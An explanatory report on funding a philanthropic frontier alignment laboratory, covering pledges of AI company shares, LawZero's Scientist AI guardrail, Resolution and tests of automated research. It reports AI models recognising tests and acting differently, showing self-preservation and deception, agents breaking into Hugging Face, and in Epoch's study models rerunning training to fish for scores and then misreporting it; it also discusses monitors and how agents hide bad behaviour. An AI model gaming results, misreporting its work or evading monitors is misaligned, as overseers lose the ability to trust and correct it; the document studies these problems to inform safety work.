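# Feasibility of a philanthropically funded frontier-scale alignment laboratory

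## What such a laboratory would be and where its money would come from

A frontier-scale alignment laboratory is a research body that works mainly to make advanced AI systems reliable and safe, and that can either train models about as capable as the world's best or work on such models in depth. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a similar purpose, and later took on investors to pay for larger models. The question of whether charity could fund such a laboratory has reopened in 2026 because shares in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have risen steeply, and charities own or expect to receive large blocks of them.

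### How companies make a frontier model

A large language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have a trillion or more. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to make those probabilities more accurate.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing power. Software feeds the model text from web pages, books and computer code, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so the error is large for a confident wrong guess and almost zero for a confident right one. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts, programming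 and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict text. It does not yet behave like an assistant, and may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Developers call the computing power for all this "compute" and measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining needs about six FLOP per weight in use for each token of text. A model that uses one trillion weights and is trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

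Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. Developers first show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Post-training strongly affects what a model refuses to do, how it treats its users and how well it works alone on long tasks. But a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly.

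Running the finished model also takes compute, as does research on it, because one experiment may involve thousands of test conversations or many small retraining runs. Researchers with a copy of the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it, but those limited to sending it text and reading the replies can only run it. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training, and researchers can use these to trace when a trait first appeared.

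Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including in untested situations. Some test models for deception or sabotage, which often requires only the ability to send them text. Others study the calculations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does, and need its weights to do so. Those studying how an unwanted behavior arises in training need checkpoints from the training run, or the means to repeat part of it with changes.

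### Three designs

A nonprofit that trains frontier models would carry out every stage of training itself. Its researchers could change the pretraining data, keep every checkpoint, rerun a stage and publish what they found. The nonprofit would also have to compete with AI companies for chips, hire engineers who can manage very large training runs, and protect its weights from theft by criminals and governments.

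A nonprofit that works on companies' models would leave the training to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and spend its money on researchers and experiments. It would study the systems that people really use, but only with the access each company allowed. Small organizations of this kind already exist. OpenAI brought in one, Redwood Research, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Resolution is larger, with a grant of $160 million.

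A nonprofit that builds on open models would download published weights and do its own post-training and experiments on them, without needing any company's permission. But the developers of most open-weight models keep the training data and code secret, which makes it hard to study where a model's traits came from. Fully open models come with data, code and checkpoints, but are generally weaker. In either case, the laboratory would be working with models below the frontier.

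Some would build no laboratory at all and give the same money to other work on AI risk.

### The sums and their terms

Almost all of the money is in shares, most of which the holders cannot yet sell. The Anthropic figures below use the company's November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share. Each $10 change in the share price changes the value of the co-founders' pledge by about $13.5 billion and that of the company's own fund by about $8.5 billion.

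| Source | Size | One-off or annual | Binding? | When the money can move | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $167 billion (end of 2025) | One-off | Yes, the foundation already owns it | Gradually; OpenAI has not listed its shares | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | One-off | No | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Seven people |
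| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | About $66 billion | One-off | Once the shares reach a charity | Mostly from spring 2027 | Employees, individually |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | One-off, with possible additions | Shares transferred, but to a fund the company owns | No timetable | Anthropic |
| Berger's projection for all AI wealth | About $40 billion | Annual | No, it is a forecast | After both companies list | Many donors |

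The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company and can appoint its board (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Valuations of the foundation's holdings vary widely. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) counts $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Olson gives $130 billion, which is 26% of a company worth $500 billion. A commentator's essay, Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, gives $180 billion, after investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

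The foundation has given away a very small part of this. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. Over the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to a Chinese news report, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has pledged $25 billion over the coming years to life sciences and "AI resilience", Pathways AI notes. The OpenAI Foundation describes the resilience programme as support for practical technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. Alignment research would fit that description, but so would much other work, and the foundation has not specified an amount for alignment. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026, so at least one of the people who would judge a proposal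 for a laboratory has worked in the field.

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion that March. By the November listing, its value had roughly tripled to $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In its filing for the listing, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled amounts, dates or recipients. They may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, a choice that has tax consequences. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes terms under which a founder could part with 98% of their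 shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

Most of this wealth is locked up, but Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* that each founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing. Together, the seven founders received nearly $2 billion before tax. None of them has publicly tied a share of the pledge to AI safety. In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave inequality as his reason for the pledge, saying he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Pollard reports that an early gift from at least one founder will go to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

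Employees are a likelier source of money for safety work. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme that matches their pledges of stock. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes reports that the news site TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion when the stock price was $95. At $83, the total would be about $66 billion. The company pays its match in a class of non-voting stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shares of that class generally convert to ordinary shares when transferred to an unaffiliated third party.

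Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants later. A gift to such a fund is final, but US law sets no date by which the money must reach a working charity. Transformer expects the money to benefit nonprofits that test models, do alignment research or design workable rules, as well as political campaigns and global health charities that distribute bed nets. Some safety organisations would refuse part of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A laboratory that evaluated Anthropic's models would face a similar conflict of interest if it were funded with Anthropic shares.

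Anthropic's own giving looks less promising for an outside laboratory. In October 2026 the company put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its total, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition would be possible at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the shares have not passed to an independent charity, and it has yet to publish most of the fund's rules. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possible use, but its worked example is the effect of AI on jobs. The company says there that it keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its recent cash commitments have a similar focus: $200 million for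 work on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

The annual figure comes from Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. He expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan stresses that this is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion in a blog post in May, using what Pollard calls "napkin math". Both estimates cover giving to all causes, and they largely count the same fortunes as the other rows of the table, but as yearly giving rather than total holdings. The figures are roughly consistent, since the four holdings total about $415 billion, which would yield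 some $40 billion a year if paid out over ten years.

New donors may be slower than that. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" early on, because they are busy and have many options.

### What AI safety receives now

Coefficient Giving is the natural yardstick because, by its own account, it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Pollard reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, or roughly $700 million a year on average, including money for global health and animal welfare. (Transformer's comparison in March implied a total nearer $4 billion.) Pathways AI puts the giving of Coefficient and similar funders at "hundreds of millions a year", also for a wider set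 of causes than safety. Neither figure isolates AI safety, but together they suggest that the whole field receives some hundreds of millions of dollars a year from philanthropy.

If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, several times what it probably receives now. No donor has promised such a share. Moskovitz and Tuna may come closest, since they have long funded safety work and invested early in Anthropic. They moved that investment into a nonprofit in 2025, but the size of the stake is not public.

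### What "billions" means

A realistic gift for a single laboratory is between $1 billion and $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation approved a total of $1 billion for all its programmes in the eight months to December 2026. The average co-founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion at the offer price, so one willing donor could in principle give even the full $10 billion.

If spent over five years, a gift of $1 billion would give the laboratory $200 million a year, and $10 billion would give it $2 billion a year. If kept as an endowment that pays out 5% annually, $10 billion would provide only $500 million a year. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, about forty times the $10 billion at the top of the range.

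## The case for a nonprofit that trains its own frontier models

Even $10 billion would be small beside what the leading companies spend, so a charity could not hope to outbuild them. Those who would still use such a gift to train frontier models argue that a laboratory must own a model, and the whole process behind it, to do some kinds of alignment research. Their arguments combine into a case with four premises:

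1. Some dangers appear only in the most capable models.
2. Some remedies work only if developers build them in from the start of pretraining.
3. AI companies will not run, or will not publish, experiments that cost them revenue.
4. Only the owner of the whole training process can stop it, repeat it or publish the results at will.

If all four claims are true, some necessary research will not happen until somebody other than an AI company trains a frontier model. Donors are among the few who could pay for that without expecting a return.

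### What would have to be true

Much of the reasoning comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who set it out most fully in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He argues that frontier models often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers cannot study that problem in a model too weak to recognise a test. In the launch statement of LawZero, the laboratory he founded in June 2025, Bengio said that frontier systems already showed signs of self-preservation and deception, and that these would increase with capability and independence. But a danger that grows with capability may still be visible, in a milder form, in weaker models. The argument holds only if researchers cannot find some dangers at all in models a year or two behind, or if the dangers change so much at the frontier that remedies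 developed on weaker models stop working. Even then, researchers might not need to train a frontier model themselves, because a company could let them study one of its own.

The strongest reason for a laboratory to do its own training is Bengio's claim that pretraining on human writing gives models human-like drives, such as self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning adds goals that nobody chose. On this view, developers who try to correct a finished model are in a "cat-and-mouse game" with a system that keeps getting better at evading them. A fair test would compare two models of the same size with the same training data, one with a remedy in place from the start of pretraining and one with the best available post-training. To justify training at frontier scale, the model with the early remedy would have to be clearly safer, and remain so at larger sizes. A laboratory could start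 from somebody else's model if more post-training closed the gap, and could demonstrate the gap cheaply if it were just as clear in small models.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition leaves AI companies little room to consider a different way of training: "It's not even money; it's attention". Wiblin gave the example of a company that moves 20% of its staff onto an unusual method and falls behind its main competitor when the method fails. Defenders of this claim would need to name experiments that companies have refused to run, or results they have withheld, and show that a donor's money would not have changed the decision. If money were the only obstacle, a grant to a company's own safety team would be much cheaper than a new laboratory. Anthropic's statement that safety research has commercial value weakens the claim for any work that also improves a product.

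A laboratory that trains its own models could halt a training run at the first sign of trouble or publish an embarrassing result, whereas an outside researcher needs permission that a company can withdraw. This argument for ownership holds only if no investor, customer, government or chip supplier can overrule the laboratory, and if no contract with a company could secure the same rights. It also requires money for more than one run, since a laboratory that spent its whole budget on a single large model could not afford to repeat the process.

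The case for a nonprofit does not depend on the companies' methods failing. Wiblin said that many safety researchers justify working on those methods by arguing that if the methods cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, removing the last ten points would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that both kinds of work can be pursued, and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies now spend.

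### Earlier proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the idea that people worried about AI should build it themselves. *Why don't we just, like, try and build safe AGI?*, a 2022 post by a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposed trying this again. It suggested that the community collect "a few billion dollars", gather its most talented people in one place and build artificial general intelligence before OpenAI or DeepMind did. The money would come entirely from members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good, and safety would be the organisation's only aim. The post included no budget or technical plan.

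One commenter asked why the poster did not do it themselves. Another pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind were already doing much safety research, and that both had close social ties to the forum's members, so outside work could plausibly reach them. A third raised an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that no billion-dollar organisation has only one aim in practice, because large sums bring in people with interests of their own. Charitable funding would remove the interests of shareholders from the laboratory, but not those of managers, staff, donors or governments.

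Others have sought government funding for what they often call a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. In 2024, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative sought at least $15 billion for its proposed *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*. Member states and their citizens would govern the laboratory democratically, and private investors would hold non-voting shares. AI companies that joined would receive a share of revenue and permanent access to the laboratory's technology. The laboratory would keep dangerous model weights secret, with oversight similar to how parliamentary committees supervise intelligence agencies.

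Most of the $15 billion would come from investors such as sovereign wealth funds and pension funds, and the laboratory would have to support itself within three or four years by licensing technology and leasing infrastructure. It would therefore need customers almost as much as a company does, and might avoid unprofitable experiments for the same reason. The initiative also assumed that the required sum would grow five to ten times a year unless AI designs became much more efficient. The second year would then require $75 billion to $150 billion, compared with the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged in total. CERN itself runs on about $1.2 billion a year by the initiative's figures, which a $10 billion gift could cover for eight years, but a physics laboratory does not have to match rivals whose spending multiplies every year. In 2024 the initiative had 32 advisers, had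 consulted the UN missions of four states, and was looking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000.

*Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Gressani, 2026) reports on Prométhée, a more recent plan for France alone, whose calculations show that the country could still finance a frontier laboratory. The plan's purpose is national independence, so alignment would not necessarily be the laboratory's main work.

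No one seems to have published a detailed plan for a philanthropic frontier laboratory in 2025 or 2026. Bengio has come closest to asking for one. In his summary of their interview, Wiblin lists philanthropy, companies and governments as possible sources of the billions of dollars that a full-scale version of LawZero's model would need.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing a kind of model that Yoshua Bengio calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes three uses for it: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people design smarter AI safely.

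Unlike an AI agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal, Scientist AI in its basic form only estimates how likely a statement is to be true, much as a weather model estimates the chance of rain. Its training data would be largely the same as an ordinary language model's, but formatted to separate what people say from what is known to be true. Most text would enter as "communication acts", in the form "someone wrote that X". Computer-checked mathematical proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements would enter as facts.

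The model would learn to explain why people say what they say by proposing statements about the world and giving each one a probability. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, its best explanation should be that they hold a false belief. The agreed facts in its training data are mainly there to teach it a format for factual statements. Users could then use that format to ask about politics or psychology, where no list of agreed truths exists. Nobody yet knows how well this would carry over from mathematics and science to human affairs. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the model to lack confidence in its answers, and Wiblin pointed out that it might then reply "I don't know" to everything.

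The other main difference is what the training rewards. Earlier researchers had considered "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, but assumed that developers would train them by reinforcement learning to predict well. Bengio objects that a system rewarded for accurate predictions about the future has an incentive to make the world more predictable, for instance by misleading people now. Scientist AI would learn only from how well it explained past data, and its training would include no signal about the effects of its own predictions, a condition he calls "consequence invariance".

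LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, software would ask Scientist AI for

P(harm | action, context),

the probability that the proposed action would cause harm in the circumstances. The software would block the action if the answer exceeded a threshold, which Bengio thinks society should set. Developers would describe harm in ordinary language, so they would not need a mathematical definition of it. If the description was ambiguous, the estimate would move away from 0 and 1, and the software would probably block the action. A similar question deals with predictions that can make themselves true, such as a trusted forecast of an election: the system would estimate what would happen if it published each answer.

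Bengio has since extended the design to agents. For each possible action, the model would estimate

P(goal achieved and safety kept | action, context),

and the system would use those estimates to choose what to do. He claims that under certain conditions the probability of the system causing harm through goals of its own becomes vanishingly small. The guarantee does not cover people who use the system to do harm or who remove its guardrail. A mathematical paper followed in July 2026, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented as a formal safety case.

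The mathematics applies only to a model that has had this training from the beginning, so LawZero may eventually need a frontier-scale run. For now it plans two cheaper kinds of experiment. It will train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data. It will also continue training larger pretrained models with the new method and measure whether they become less deceptive as they train. LawZero must also show that these larger models remain as capable, which has proved difficult. Bengio said that most open-weight models his team tried score worse on standard tests after even a little extra training, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests.

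Bengio thinks that altering an existing model will "probably" be good enough, even without the guarantee, so LawZero is a weaker example of a remedy that has to begin in pretraining. Its methods are also closer to those of a laboratory that builds on open models. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that his group was already using the leading open models. He plans to use the experiments to persuade companies to pay for the full-scale model.

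### LawZero's money, staff and computers

LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Its donors included Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave a grant that LawZero (2025) said would support work on safety tests and algorithms. By April 2026 LawZero had raised a total of about $35 million from philanthropy.

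Governments then became much larger backers. In February 2026 Canada signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was starting a campaign to expand to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). It had about 30 at the time. In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). The full amount would roughly equal one year of a $1 billion gift spread over five years, and would be far less than the billions Bengio wants for a full-scale model.

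Some of the money will pay for a Berlin office and for dedicated computing power in Canada, through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The chipmaker NVIDIA has also donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and testing parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero has not published how much computing power either arrangement provides, so outsiders cannot tell how large a model it could train.

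LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure, yet two governments now promise roughly six times what donors had given by April. Canada's AI minister described the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Nothing suggests that either government has interfered with the research, but the minister's aim differs from Bengio's, and the LessWrong reply predicted this kind of second aim.

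### Whether anyone would use a safer design

Companies and their customers may ignore a safe design that is less capable than its rivals. Wiblin gave Bengio two reasons to expect Scientist AI to be less capable. A system that only makes predictions cannot run experiments to learn how the world works, and a model that knows a lot may still be bad at practical tasks such as using a website. Critics add that frontier models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

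Bengio's most practical reply is that a guardrail does not have to compete with the agents it checks. Companies could add one to their existing monitors without changing how they train their models, and the lower risk would allow more time to develop the agent version. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

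He also expects a full Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model with the same data and computing power. It would have to reason in explicit steps, somewhat like a mathematical proof, and it would learn about causes, which stay the same when surface patterns change. It could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could choose experiments by calculating how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and the guardrail would reject harmful ones. Most techniques companies use to build and improve models would still apply.

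Wiblin doubted this, because companies would surely invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were concentrating on small improvements to their existing methods. The mathematics is now public, but the capability advantage is still a prediction, which LawZero can only partly test with its small models. Bengio also suggests that middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia could use the method to make safety the distinguishing feature of their own AI, and might overtake the leading companies that way.

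The guardrail may need to be nearly as capable as a frontier model, because a much weaker one might miss harm that a frontier agent had hidden well. Wiblin understood that Anthropic had tried different models for monitoring Mythos and had chosen Mythos itself because it was the most intelligent. Bengio answers that an intelligent monitor is no use if it shares the agent's hidden goals and lets bad actions through, whereas Scientist AI would have no such goals. Trials against frontier agents could show how much weaker a guardrail can be and still catch their harmful actions, and therefore whether LawZero needs a frontier-scale model even for its first product.

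## The case for a large nonprofit that works on other companies' models

A nonprofit can leave the cost of frontier training to the companies and spend its money on researchers, experiments and the use of existing models. The main example is Resolution, which began in June 2026 and was called Sequent for its first two weeks. Its founders came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies pure mathematics to alignment.

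### Resolution's plan and money

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was AISI's chief scientist and had previously worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. He helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The other founders are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. A few research directors will run their own teams and report to Irving.

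In July 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution will pass a small part of the money on to other alignment researchers. It will pay its staff well above nonprofit norms, though it cannot match the equity that AI companies offer. It will also buy model access for its AI agents and chips for small and medium experiments, but it plans no large training runs.

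The founders intended to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times that if they could show they were exploring many lines of research in parallel. The larger sum would be $1 billion or more, the low end of what one large donor might give.

Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code would do much of the labour by writing software, running experiments and working on proofs, and models from other companies would check the results. Any paying customer can use such agents, but companies now withhold some of their newest models and may give only organisations with good security access to them. Resolution hopes its findings will change how companies train their models, starting with post-training. It would need a company to test any remedy that has to begin with frontier-scale pretraining, as Bengio's strongest guarantee does.

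### Why theory might be a better check

AI companies mostly test models in situations they control, then infer how the models will behave elsewhere. Resolution's founders think this is unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligent system before someone trains it, because knowing only that a method works in tests makes it hard to predict when it will fail. They want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue in other situations, based on either a better science of how neural networks learn or mathematical proof.

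Automation makes this more urgent, because agents can produce experimental results faster than people can judge them, and may adjust an experiment until its numbers look good. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so the founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They would still run experiments to test their theories' predictions, so a false result would have to get past both the theory and the experiment. They concede that their theories will describe simplified systems, and that even a formal proof would leave some doubt.

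One kind of result they want is an asymptotic guarantee. Take debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that the judge can find the flaw in one step of an argument that is too long to check in full. A guarantee for debate would have the form

P(unsafe behaviour after n steps of training) ≤ ε, for all sufficiently large n,

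where ε is a risk that people will tolerate. "Asymptotic" means that the result holds once training has gone on long enough and used enough data. It need not tell anyone how long that is. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to prove them for neural networks either. It would prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. The value of the proofs therefore depends on how much confidence survives when the assumptions are only roughly true.

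The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another nonprofit, shares Resolution's approach. RESI's founders, who include cryptographers, hope to define safety properties precisely, as cryptography did with secrecy, and then design systems that provably have them.

### Why one large organisation

Resolution's founders do not expect any single approach to succeed, so they want to pursue many at once. If ten approaches each had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, though mistakes shared across approaches would lower that figure.

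The founders also expect the bets to interact. Game theory might show that debate has a safe equilibrium, in which neither system can gain by arguing dishonestly, but that would be useless if training never led the systems there. Learning theory, which Timaeus works on, might predict where training does lead and how to redirect it. Together, the two results could make debate usable. The founders think such combinations arise when researchers talk constantly, whereas separate organisations that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

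A large nonprofit can also avoid duplicating costs. Ten small nonprofits that wanted to borrow unreleased models might each need secure computers and specialist staff, whereas one large organisation would pay for these once. The same applies to the engineers who build tools for running AI agents. Donors would have only one organisation to assess.

Joining an AI company would have solved the problems of access and security and let the founders see how the models are trained. They stayed outside partly because they "might need to yell". If they find only reasons to think alignment is very hard, they want to be free to publicise them. They also believe that safety research inside companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work there would pull them towards the same ones. Their concern is similar to Bengio's complaint about the companies' limited attention,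 but their remedy is much cheaper than training a frontier model.

Resolution is only partly independent of the companies, because it needs their models and its only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic.

### Grants that grow with results

A researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed another way to spend large sums on automated work. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that AI may advance so quickly that donors should aim to spend $1–50 billion a year on safety within two to three years. Hiring alone could not absorb that much. Any capable team, including at a university or company, could apply with a "pipeline", an automated research process that should produce more safety as it uses more compute. The grants would then grow in stages.

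| Grant | For compute and scaling | For staff and overheads | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | An agreed measure of safety rises with spending |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | For example, four more data points show little or no fall in returns |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | Returns have still not diminished, and the results remain useful for safety |
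| $1 billion | Not specified | Not specified | None given |

The second and third grants might be only a few months apart, and the team would have to publish enough detail for others to copy the work. Resolution's base grant happens to be the same size as the third-stage grant. But Coefficient made that grant about a month after the launch, and the conditions on the remaining money concern hiring and compute, not research results.

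Measuring safety is the hard part. One suggestion is to count the distinct and seriously misaligned "features" that agents find inside a model, with a human expert judging their quality. Features are patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to concepts. A commenter objected that a well-behaved model would also need features for bad behaviour, to recognise it. More generally, an agent trying to raise a number may find ways that have nothing to do with safety. The author accepts that this may happen to every measure, and says donors should stop the programme if it does. Another commenter feared that each team would chase its own measure in isolation, and preferred open collaboration among small groups.

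The author thinks monitoring is the best place to start because it can be scored by having one set of agents try to hide bad behaviour while another tries to catch it. Conceptual research would be more valuable, but the author found current models poor at it and suspects that making them better at it would also help companies build more powerful AI.

### How well agents do research now

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, a topic on Resolution's list. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips.

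The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The papers' original authors then graded both results as conference reviewers would and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

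Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A $100 million grant would pay for about 33,000 such budgets, but buying more of this labour would achieve little if agents cannot use the budgets they already have. The study covered only two questions. Its graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own methods. Still, a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

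A more measurable task also proved too hard for the models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better post-training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent method that humans had invented and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its method produced none.

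Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting. If misreporting is common, people must check every result, and the time they have for checking will limit how much automated research a laboratory can use.

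Newer models do better, but not well enough to work unsupervised. GPT-6 Astra got the best score on Epoch's task, largely by rebuilding part of the human method, which it appeared to remember from its training data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested models on some of Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects, and the best model scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

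Yet AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These findings are compatible with the failed projects, because agents can greatly speed up a team when people choose the questions and judge the answers. Resolution expects to begin with people and agents working together in this way.

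### Errors that reviewers miss

Faster research on capabilities does not guarantee faster research on alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capabilities researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again, but alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster. They have to judge how much indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, reveals about real-world behaviour. People are bad at such judgements, and often cannot tell when an AI has made a bad one.

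The paper deals with agents that are not trying to sabotage the work. Even so, training rewards them for research that people approve of, so their remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss. Some will be unlike human errors. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would show the model being examined that it is in a test. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow.

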